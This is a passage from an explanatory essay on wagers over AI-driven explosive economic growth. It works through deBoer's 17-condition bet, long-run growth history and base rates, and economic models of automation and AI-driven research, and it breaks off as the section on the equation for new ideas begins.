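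| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal incomes to 1 for total inequality, is below 0.60; the top 1% get less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean |

Most of these limits are very generous. GDP could grow by 10.5 percent a year for three years without passing the 35 percent limit. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP growth averages only about 10 percent a year up to 2030 and is fastest at the end, so GDP would probably still be within the limit in February 2029.

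The productivity condition is stricter, since it limits growth to 20 percent over three years, or 6.3 percent a year. For GDP to rise by 35 percent within that limit, people would have to work roughly 12 percent more hours. DeBoer would probably lose if GDP grew by much more than 6 percent a year, but he could win with growth of 5 percent, more than twice the usual rate. One Manifold trader complained that deBoer would still win if growth fell just short of his limits, even though such growth would be unprecedented.

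Alexander does not seem to have accepted the offer. In June, in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander 2026), he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be capable of 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25 percent chance that it would be doing half of those jobs within three years of reaching that point. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6 percent, and even then the change might not come until 2030. DeBoer was therefore asking him to bet on a faster disruption than he thought likely, although a much smaller disruption could break one of the bet's conditions.

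### Why 17 safe predictions can make a risky bet

DeBoer wins only if all 17 conditions hold. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^17, or about 17 percent. At 97 percent each it would be 60 percent, and at 99 percent each it would be 84 percent. Moll uses similar reasoning against a boom when he lists five assumptions that all have to be true, but in deBoer's offer it works against the sceptic.

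But like Moll's assumptions, deBoer's conditions are probably not independent. A depression severe enough to push unemployment above 18 percent would probably also reduce share prices and office jobs. If the 17 conditions always held or failed together, his chance of winning would be 90 percent.

In February 2026, traders on Manifold gave him a 61 percent chance of meeting all 17 conditions. According to a comment on a Manifold page that priced each condition separately, those prices ranged from 87 to 92 percent. If the conditions were independent, these prices would imply a much lower chance of meeting them all. Traders may have thought the conditions were closely linked. The separate prices may also have been too low, since someone who is 99 percent sure of a condition has little reason to buy at 90 percent and wait three years for a small profit in play money.

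The condition about occupations is the least likely to be met, at 71 percent on the page with separate prices for each condition. The chance of meeting all 17 conditions can't be higher than the chance of meeting this one. A forum user called zeshen sided with deBoer on every other condition, but thought a small occupation could easily lose half its jobs.

The disagreement comes partly from the word "category". The BLS divides jobs into 22 major civilian groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. Suppose each group or occupation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses half its jobs is then about 2 percent for the major groups but about 55 percent for 800 detailed occupations. DeBoer could have avoided most of this risk by specifying the major groups or setting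 a minimum number of workers.

If translators lost half their jobs, deBoer would lose the whole bet, even if AI caused no other disruption and GDP grew by 2 percent a year. Like the other bets, his offer doesn't require that AI cause the changes, so a war or pandemic could break several conditions.

### What the results could reveal about a later boom

Brynjolfsson's target is below the average rate of productivity growth since 1947, so reaching it would be very weak evidence of explosive growth. Suppose someone sees a 20 percent chance of a boom by 2033. They think Brynjolfsson is certain to win if the boom is coming and 90 percent likely to win if it isn't. His win should raise their estimate to only about 22 percent. A win for Gordon would be much more informative, because it would require several years of unusually slow growth just when a boom should have been building.

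Average productivity growth over the decade will be more useful to know than who won the bet. On the gradual path described earlier, income per head grows by 3, 4 and 6 percent in 2027, 2028 and 2029. If productivity grew at the same rates, its growth would average about 2.8 percent for the decade, compared with 2.1 percent if it grew by 2 percent in each of those years. Brynjolfsson would win in both cases. Growth in 2029 would show the difference more clearly, because the decade average includes the slow years after the pandemic.

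DeBoer could also win on the gradual path. By the end of 2028, GDP would be only about 10 percent higher than in early 2026, well within his limits, even though growth was on its way to 14 percent. His win would rule out a very early boom but not one in the 2030s. The clearest early sign for MacAskill's side would be productivity growth above 8 percent in a single year, which would violate the productivity condition. That rate would be more than three times the postwar average, and growth would still have several years to reach 15 percent.

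## How fast economies have grown in the past

The odds on these bets depend partly on how often economies have grown by 15 or 30 percent in a year. The United States has grown by more than 15 percent in a year only during the Second World War, and the world economy has never come near 30. But growth of 3 percent was also unheard of until the last two centuries, so people who agree about the history can draw opposite conclusions about whether explosive growth is likely.

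### Steady growth and long acceleration

US income per head has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, as Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). That has made Americans nearly 30 times as rich. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during this period, but none changed the growth rate for long. Someone who expects AI to be a similar technology has good reason to expect growth of about 2 percent a year again.

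But this steady growth is fairly recent. Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, uses France to represent the leading economies because its records go back far. French income per head rose by only 27 percent between 1300 and 1820, then grew about 21-fold by 2019.

World output has been speeding up for much longer. The table shows average growth rates calculated from Roodman's estimates.

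| Period | World output at the end, in billions of 1990 dollars | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2 | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 22 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4.9% |
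| 1973–2019 | 73,640 | 3.4% |

The early figures are little more than guesses. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, roughly what a person needs to survive. His error margins are 1 percent for the year 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an old book.

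Errors of this size can make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't, or hide an acceleration that did happen. In Roodman's figures, growth averaged 0.04 percent a year in the 10,000 years before 1 CE and 0.08 percent in the 1,500 years after. If output in 1 CE was 50 percent higher than he estimates, the rate for the later period falls to 0.06 percent and most of the difference disappears. The evidence for faster growth since 1500 is much better.

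### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman's model assumes that a larger world economy grows faster. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, the equation is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, and s and B are constants that Roodman estimates from the data. If B were zero, the growth rate would stay constant. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

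Each doubling therefore takes about a third less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite number of years, so output becomes infinite. Roodman's median date for this is 2047. He doesn't believe that output can be infinite, but thinks the result suggests that the world economy is less stable than it looks. When he let production use up natural resources in a related model, the explosion turned into a collapse.

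Barnett's bets depend on when growth first passes 30 percent. Davidson reports that the model's median date for this is 2043, with an 80 percent chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065. Barnett needs it to happen before 2043, so his chance under the model is a little less than even.

That is probably too generous. With Roodman's estimates, the equation implies growth of about 7 percent in 2019, but the world economy grew by about 3 percent. Starting from 3 percent and keeping the same value of B, growth would not reach 30 percent until the 2070s.

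The forecast also depends on the choice of data. Roodman's four versions put the median date for infinite output between 2041 and 2073. Davidson found that the model puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% if the data start in 1300 or earlier, but not if they start in 1600 or later. Much of the case for explosive growth this century therefore depends on the oldest figures, which are the least reliable.

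### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, whom Kling placed on Moll's side of the 2026 bet, explains the same history as a few separate periods of steady growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), he calls these periods growth modes. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest, so total growth speeds up once it has become large. Hanson combines an old mode x and a new mode y with this formula:

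total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The higher the value of *a*, the more sudden the change. His best fit has a sharp change from hunting to farming and a very slow one from farming to industry. Output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode.

Economies grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, world output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson based this on only two earlier jumps, which is very little evidence for such an extraordinary forecast.

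Hanson's model has a mixed record so far. He thought the world economy was slowly moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 percent a year, but growth has stayed near 3 percent. When he fitted the model only to data from before 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which added four modes together, predicted 35-fold growth.

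Hanson's dates for the next growth mode range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version and on what he assumes the modes have in common. Several fall in the 2060s and 2070s. He can therefore expect growth to accelerate sharply this century and still bet against 15 percent growth by 2033.

Garfinkel prefers an account in which growth rose once, around the Industrial Revolution, with no long acceleration before it. That account gives much less reason to expect another rise. Some of Roodman's results support Garfinkel's account. When Roodman fitted his model only to earlier data, world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of his simulations, which suggests that something new had happened.

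Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the data from 1 to 1500 were too poor to show acceleration. But he argued that growth had sped up gradually since 1500, as Roodman's model predicts, and that a theory with separate modes can fit almost anything because it has more numbers to adjust. Karnofsky left both possibilities open in his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*.

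### Why the acceleration stopped

In a famous 1960 forecast, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used this kind of curve to project that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, which was last month. They were apparently joking about the exact day, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

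Davidson thinks this change in population growth also explains why economic growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, extra output fed more people, and more people came up with more ideas for raising output. From about 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. Economic growth in those countries then levelled off. World economic growth kept rising until the 1960s, but mainly because poorer countries were catching up.

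This is a strong objection to extending Roodman's curve into the future, because the curve assumes that a larger economy still leads to faster growth. World output since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts from earlier data, though it is still higher than in 20 to 30 percent of the model's simulations.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks acceleration could resume if AI systems did the work of the missing people. The long record is then a reason to expect fast growth only for someone who already expects AI to replace human workers, including researchers. It isn't separate evidence that AI will replace them soon.

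### How often growth has passed the thresholds

Even the United States has grown faster than 10 percent a year. Its real GDP grew by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*. These figures contradict an objection Davidson discusses, that no country has ever grown faster than 10 percent a year.

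The 2026 bet uses GDP per head and measures growth from the previous peak. Official quarterly GDP figures begin only in 1947, so the table applies that test to annual figures, using census estimates of the population.

| Year | Real GDP growth | GDP per head compared with its previous peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 12.9% | about 5% below |
| 1941 | 17.7% | about 17% above |
| 1942 | 18.9% | about 18% above |
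| 1943 | 17.0% | about 15.4% above |
| 1944 | 8.0% | about 7% above |

The fast-growth side would have won in each year from 1941 to 1943, though only narrowly in 1943. The previous-peak rule correctly excludes 1936, when the economy was still recovering from the Depression. It doesn't exclude the war years, because output per head had passed its 1929 level by 1940.

The wartime boom would be hard to repeat. In 1940 the United States still had millions of unemployed people who could work in arms factories, while today's economy is close to full employment. Much of the extra output was weapons, and GDP fell 11.6 percent in 1946 as the government stopped buying them.

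These years also show why it is risky to treat annual growth rates as independent draws from a bell curve. US growth from 1930 to 2025 averaged 3.3 percent with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*. If growth followed a bell curve with those values, it would reach at least 17 percent about once in 560 years, but the United States had three such years in a row.

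Catch-up growth in East Asia has come close to the 15 percent threshold. Official figures show growth of about 15 percent in South Korea in 1973 and in China in 1984, and about 14 percent in China in 2007. Because their populations were also growing, GDP per head rose by only 13 or 14 percent. The United States has less room for this kind of growth because it has far less to copy from other countries.

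Guyana has grown much faster since it began producing oil offshore at the end of 2019. Its real GDP rose by more than 40 percent in 2020 and more than 60 percent in 2022. But Guyana has fewer than a million people, so a few oil platforms could raise its GDP by that much. To reach the growth rate in the 2026 bet, a new industry would have to add more than $4.5 trillion to US output in a year.

Ireland's GDP jumped by about 25 percent in 2015 without a comparable rise in what Irish people produced or earned. Multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries, so profits from goods made elsewhere began to count as Irish output. A bet on Irish GDP per head with a 15 percent threshold would have paid out. The same transfers would have added well under 1 percent to US GDP, so this kind of distortion is a much greater risk for bets on small countries.

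None of these national booms brought the world near Barnett's 30 percent threshold. On Roodman's figures, the fastest annual growth in world output since 1950 was about 7 percent, in 1964. Growth has also fallen far short of Karnofsky's fourfold threshold. In the best 20-year period since 1950, from 1953 to 1973, world output grew to 2.6 times its starting level.

### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases, and the set of cases is called the reference class. An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero but may still be possible. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of its chance. The rule starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely. If the event has not happened in N years, the chance of it happening in the next n years is n / (N + n + 1).

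The table applies the rule to the seven years from 2027 to 2033 for the US bet, and to the 16 years from 2027 to 2042 for Barnett's. The exceptions are the second row, which counts past seven-year periods directly, and the last row, which gives the forecast from Roodman's model.

| Bet | Reference class | Chance that the fast-growth side wins |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP per head, 15% by 2033 | US years since 1946 | 8% |
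| US GDP per head, 15% by 2033 | Seven-year periods since 1930, including the war | 10% |
| World output, 30% before 2043 | Years since 1951 | 17% |
| World output, 30% before 2043 | Years since 1871 | 9% |
| World output, 30% before 2043 | Years since 10,000 BCE | 0.1% |
| World output, 30% before 2043 | Roodman's accelerating curve | just under 50% |

Probability estimates for Barnett's bet range from almost zero to almost half, though all use the same history. Giving all 12,000 years equal weight makes a boom look almost impossible, because most of those years came before modern science and industry. Looking at how the growth rate changed over the same period makes a boom look likely. Which approach is better depends on whether the causes of past increases in growth still operate, and we can't tell that from the numbers.

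Davidson points out that someone in 1750, when growth had never passed 0.3 percent, would have been wrong to rule out 3 percent. But the rise took more than 150 years. Someone who bet in 1750 that growth would not reach 3 percent within 20 years would have won, and so would their children and grandchildren if they had made the same bet. Past growth rates are therefore a better guide for a bet with a short deadline than for one with a long deadline. Davidson also gives the steady modern record more weight for the near future, because its data are more recent and more reliable.

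For the 2026 bet, a starting probability of 5 to 10 percent seems reasonable, and part of that is the chance of another major war. MacAskill needs a probability of more than 20 percent to break even, so he has to justify the difference with evidence about AI. For Barnett's bet, any starting probability from 1 to 20 percent is defensible, depending on which past years seem most relevant.

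## What happens to growth when AI replaces labour in production

Patel and Barnett both expect fast growth because firms could build machine workers much faster than the human population grows. Standard growth models support this reasoning, but they also show that replacing workers isn't enough for 15 percent growth. The machines must also be cheap and take over a large part of the economy's work within a few years.

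### An economy that runs on capital alone

The textbook model of growth, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, relates output to capital and labour:

output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

K is the stock of capital, L is the amount of labour, A is technology, and α is capital's share of income, about 0.4 in the United States. Clancy and Besiroglu explain that doubling both capital and labour should double output because firms could duplicate what they already have.

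Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32 percent, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. Economists call this diminishing returns. Capital also wears out by about 5 percent a year, so twice as much capital needs twice as much replacement. A country that invests a constant share of its income eventually needs all of that investment to replace old machines and equip new workers. After that, only better technology can make people richer.

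Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. Doubling the number of machines then doubles the workforce too, so output doubles and the diminishing returns disappear. The equation becomes output = a × K, where a is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If people save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, then:

growth = s × a − δ

In a rich economy, people invest about a quarter of output, and each dollar of capital yields about 33 cents of output a year. With depreciation of 5 percent a year, growth is then 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3 percent. Full automation would therefore leave growth roughly where it is now, though it could continue without new workers or new inventions. Capital already grows about as fast as output, so today's values must give roughly today's growth rate.

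To grow by 15 percent a year at the same saving rate, the economy would need about 80 cents of output from each dollar of capital. Higher saving would also raise growth, as the table shows.

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people invest 25% of output | Growth if people invest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3% | 8% |
| $0.50 | 7.5% | 15% |
| $0.80 | 15% | 27% |
| $1.40 | 30% | 51% |

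A model of automation by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

Automation also changes how long a technological improvement raises growth. In Solow's model, a single improvement speeds up growth only until diminishing returns set in again. In the fully automated economy, an improvement that doubled output per dollar of capital from 33 to 66 cents would permanently raise growth from about 3 to 11.5 percent.

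### How cheap a machine worker has to be

Output per dollar of capital could rise substantially if machine workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu use figures of $70 trillion for US capital and 165 million for US workers, or about $420,000 of capital per worker. If firms could add a machine worker by spending $15,000 on computer chips, their next dollar of investment would produce far more output than it does now.

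Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at $15,000 by assuming that software can match a human brain with about 10^15 operations per second, the same figure Barnett used. Ignoring depreciation, they find that growth would exceed 30 percent a year if people invested at least 20 percent of output. That implies about $1.50 of output a year from each dollar of capital. The next table applies their formula to other costs, with 25 percent of output invested and 5 percent depreciation.

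| Hardware cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 33% |
| $37,000 | $0.80 | 15% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 2.5% |

The last row applies if matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, which is within the range of published estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices. A tenfold difference in the estimate of the computation needed therefore separates ordinary growth from growth faster than any large economy has managed. But Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. At that pace, an AI worker that costs $150,000 would cost about $37,000 after five years.

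Their calculation favours fast growth in other ways. It covers only the cost of computing, although physical work also needs robots, and a welding robot cost about $100,000 when they wrote. They assume that huge orders for chips would not push up their price. Chips also become obsolete much faster than buildings. If all capital lost 30 percent of its value each year, growth with $15,000 workers would be 7.5 percent instead of 33 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this problem and calculate that investing 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring growth back to 30 percent.

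### Weak links

So far, we have assumed that machines can do every task. If they can do only some, the remaining tasks can hold back the whole economy. For example, AI might design a thousand houses in an afternoon, but builders would still have to put them up.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and even an unlimited supply of some of them produces only limited output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also co-authored Anthropic's model.

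Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how far output could rise if automated tasks became free and unlimited. If f is the share of tasks that people still have to do, output can rise by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks people still do | Rise in output if σ is 0.5 | Rise in output if σ is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times |

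In the first row, where σ is 0.5, output doubles because half the tasks become free, then doubles again because the people who used to do them move to the other half. If this happened over ten years, growth would average 15 percent a year. Weak links therefore limit how large the economy can become, but it could still grow very fast for a decade before reaching that limit.

The table exaggerates the likely gains, because no machine makes a task free and unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the existing human input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They also estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce.

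Spending also shifts toward weak links as other sectors become more productive. American farming is the standard example. Around 1900, farms employed roughly 40 percent of US workers. Tractors and combine harvesters then made farmers much more productive, but people wanted only so much more food, so they spent the savings on other things. Farming is now about 1 percent of GDP, and doubling its productivity again would barely affect national growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies this reasoning to AI and shows that growth can stay steady even when machines do almost everything, because growth is limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve.

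Suppose the work people still do accounts for 40 percent of spending and its output grows by 2 percent a year. For the economy to grow by 15 percent a year, everything else has to grow by about 24 percent. If automated products become so cheap that human work's share of spending rises to 60 percent, everything else has to grow by about 35 percent. AI therefore has to improve at an increasing rate, or keep taking over new tasks, to hold growth at 15 percent.

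Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much this matters in practice, starting with US businesses since 1950. They found that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, nearly all the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the benefit came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

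They then simulated the future with a model based on this history. Growth speeds up very slowly, eventually reaching at least 5 percent a year. In the January 2026 version, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19 percent higher by 2060. An extra 4 percent over 20 years is about 0.2 percentage points of additional growth a year.

One simulation of the model ends with full automation and infinite output. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The two simulations look very similar for the first 75 years, so in this model, whether full automation ever arrives hardly affects the bets.

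This result depends on the assumption that AI will spread somewhat like earlier kinds of automation, which MacAskill's side disputes. Jones and Tonetti also call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each period. A model with much faster automation gives a very different result. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

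### Why two forecasts from one formula differ tenfold

The smallest forecasts come from a much simpler calculation. When a technology makes part of the economy's work cheaper, the gain in TFP is approximately:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

If AI made 10 percent of all work 20 percent cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by 2 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

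Daron Acemoglu used this formula in 2024 to get the lowest estimate in Cunningham's collection, 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in their reply that year and got about 0.7 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the gap to their different inputs.

Acemoglu's result depends on AI affecting only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, according to *Eureka all day long* (2025). His estimate of 0.07 points a year, or 0.7 percent in total, then implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent. Aghion and Bunel's result requires the product of these two numbers to be ten times as large, for example through five times as many tasks and twice the saving. Neither change seems outlandish, so the formula can't settle the argument without good evidence about what AI can do and how many firms will use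 it.

The formula is also accurate only for fairly small changes. It estimates a rise in the level of productivity, so growth slows again once the technology has spread, unless AI learns to do more tasks or does them more cheaply. It leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity encourages. Such a forecast is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI could do half of all work.

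### What it takes to reach 15.4 percent

Korinek and colleagues, who built Anthropic's model, start from the same formula but let its inputs grow quickly. Their three scenarios for the start of 2030 use these assumptions:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
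| Share of all people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. In the substantial scenario, AI does or helps with 12 percent of the work, and its gain is 0.45 when measured in logarithms, as the model does. Labour is 60 percent of the economy's costs, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 percent. The full model gives these results for 2030:

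| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

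GDP rises by much more than TFP because automation shifts work to machines and firms buy more of them. In the model, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and AI can't do any physical work. Physical work therefore limits output, and in the extreme scenario physical workers' wages are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, while wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower.

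The growth rates in the table are changes in logarithms, and a log change of 15.4 percent equals ordinary growth of 16.6 percent. This explains Anthropic's 4.5-year doubling time, and it means MacAskill's side would win the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* in this scenario.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of people's tasks and people use it for about 10 percent of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. For the extreme scenario to happen, this share has to rise more than 20-fold, to 30 percent, in three and a half years, and the gain from each use has to grow as well.

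Investment has to rise almost as sharply. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock grows roughly 16 percent a year and by 2030 is about two thirds larger than in mid-2026. Each dollar of capital yields only about 26 cents of output in this model, so under the growth formula above, investment would have to average around three quarters of GDP, about three times the usual share.

Americans could hardly save that much, so most of the money would have to come from abroad. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns, and it leaves out people's decisions about saving. Korinek and colleagues admit that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less capital than this. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance around the world and build in a year or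 two.

If the capital stock responded only a third as strongly, GDP in 2030 would be 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent. If growth fell in proportion, it would be about 12 percent, and MacAskill's side would not yet have won. Even this weaker response would require investment far above normal.

Several outside economists, including Moll, commented on a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible. The model leaves out advanced robots, which could remove its main weak link, and gives AI only a small role in speeding up research. Even so, growth in the model can reach 15 percent without full automation.

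### Moll and Imas's conditions

Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires five assumptions. Four concern production and spending, and the fifth is that AI automates research and so speeds up technological progress.

Their first condition is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. One reason to doubt this is that a job is more than a list of tasks. *The task is not the job*, which draws on the forthcoming book *Messy Jobs*, argues that AI could take over most of a junior analyst's tasks without eliminating the job. A talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance similarly argues that most careers combine thinking with physical and social work, such as persuading colleagues or taking responsibility for a decision. Only a few percent of jobs are almost purely cognitive, so the rest would limit the gains.

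Erdil and Besiroglu reply that slow automation would only postpone the boom. When tasks are complements, automating the last ones is the most valuable because it removes the final bottlenecks. If AI took over 1 percent of tasks every year, growth would be modest at first and extremely fast near the end. They also doubt that the process could take 80 years, since computing gets cheaper and software improves. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest it could plausibly take.

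That is a good answer to someone who thinks explosive growth will never happen. It does little to help MacAskill, because even a 15-year transition that began today would end long after his deadline, and growth would be fastest at the end. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with that of Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

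Governments could also slow automation, as Caplan expects. His example is nuclear power, but Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with nuclear weapons. Countries have strong military and economic reasons to want AI, so they would probably evade agreements to hold it back. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology from rivals by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway. A country can much more easily enforce restrictions on AI at home, such as requiring a human doctor or lawyer to approve its work, and the 2026 bet depends on a single country.

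The second condition is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Imas expects them to shift their spending to what he calls the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. Therapy and live music are obvious candidates. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that even if machines can make almost anything cheaply, some things will still be scarce, though not the same things as now. If human attention is one of them, a growing share of spending will go to work that can't be sped up.

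Erdil and Besiroglu think arguments of this kind often underestimate AI that could do any job, and rarely include numbers. By their formula, output could rise 100-fold with σ at 0.5 even if people insisted on humans for a tenth of all tasks. Their reply is weaker if that share grows, which it could, because people who become 20 times richer may want human service in many places where they now accept a machine.

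Land, energy and raw materials could limit spending in the same way. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, notes that even 3.5 percent annual growth would make the world economy about 30 times as large in a century. He doubts that the resources it uses now would be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They conclude that the economy could grow about 100-fold before hitting these limits. At 30 percent growth a year, it would reach that size in less than 18 years.

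Barnett makes a similar argument. But for a bet, the total supply of sunlight matters less than how soon people can build the solar panels, power lines and chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China's catch-up growth, which briefly reached 15 percent a year, and argue that AI could help people build even faster.

The third condition is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Workers are also customers, so if they lose their wages to AI, they may not be able to afford what it makes. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas noted that all the forecasts in Cunningham's collection were positive. He had found no discussion of a collapse in demand in the economics papers behind them.

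In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, while capital owners' income is 81 percent higher. The owners therefore have the money to buy the extra output, but they have to spend or invest that money. The model assumes that they do, and leaves out the possibility that falling demand could make unemployment worse.

Those who expect fast growth can answer that the owners would invest because the returns would be high. Rich people tend to save more of their income, and by the growth formula, extra saving speeds up an automated economy as long as it goes into new machines. Erdil and Besiroglu mention this possibility but add that people who expect to be much richer soon might save less now. They also find that growth would fall only slightly if investments took a few years to produce results. Their model doesn't address the harder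 problem of whether firms would build factories before they could see who would buy the products. Government transfers to workers could help, but Congress would have to pass them in time.

The fourth condition is that AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. Erdil and Besiroglu don't discuss cyberattacks, but they consider the related problem that firms might not trust AI enough to let it work unsupervised. They accept that explosive growth might not happen if people had to keep doing 25 percent of tasks for this reason and σ were as low as 0.33. They consider both numbers unfavourable and this outcome unlikely.

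The effect of cyberattacks on growth depends on how the damage changes over time. If attacks destroyed 2 percent of output every year, the economy would be 2 percent smaller but would grow just as fast. A sudden increase in damage can lower growth for a single year. If output would otherwise have grown by 17 percent and new attacks destroyed 5 percent of it, growth that year would be 11 percent. Attacks that ruined equipment would do more lasting harm, because they would act like faster depreciation. In the automated economy that grows by 15 percent a year, losing an extra 5 percent of the capital stock each year would cut growth to 10 percent for as long as the attacks continued.

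## What happens to growth when AI does research

Moll and Imas's fifth condition for double-digit growth is that AI automates research and so speeds up technological progress. MacAskill's side of the bet relies heavily on this condition. A good idea can make every worker and machine more productive, while an extra machine worker adds only its own output.

Research by AI could also create a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more AI researchers, whose ideas raise productivity and therefore output. But ideas may become harder to find as technology advances. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

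### The equation for new ideas

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the standard equation for technological progress:

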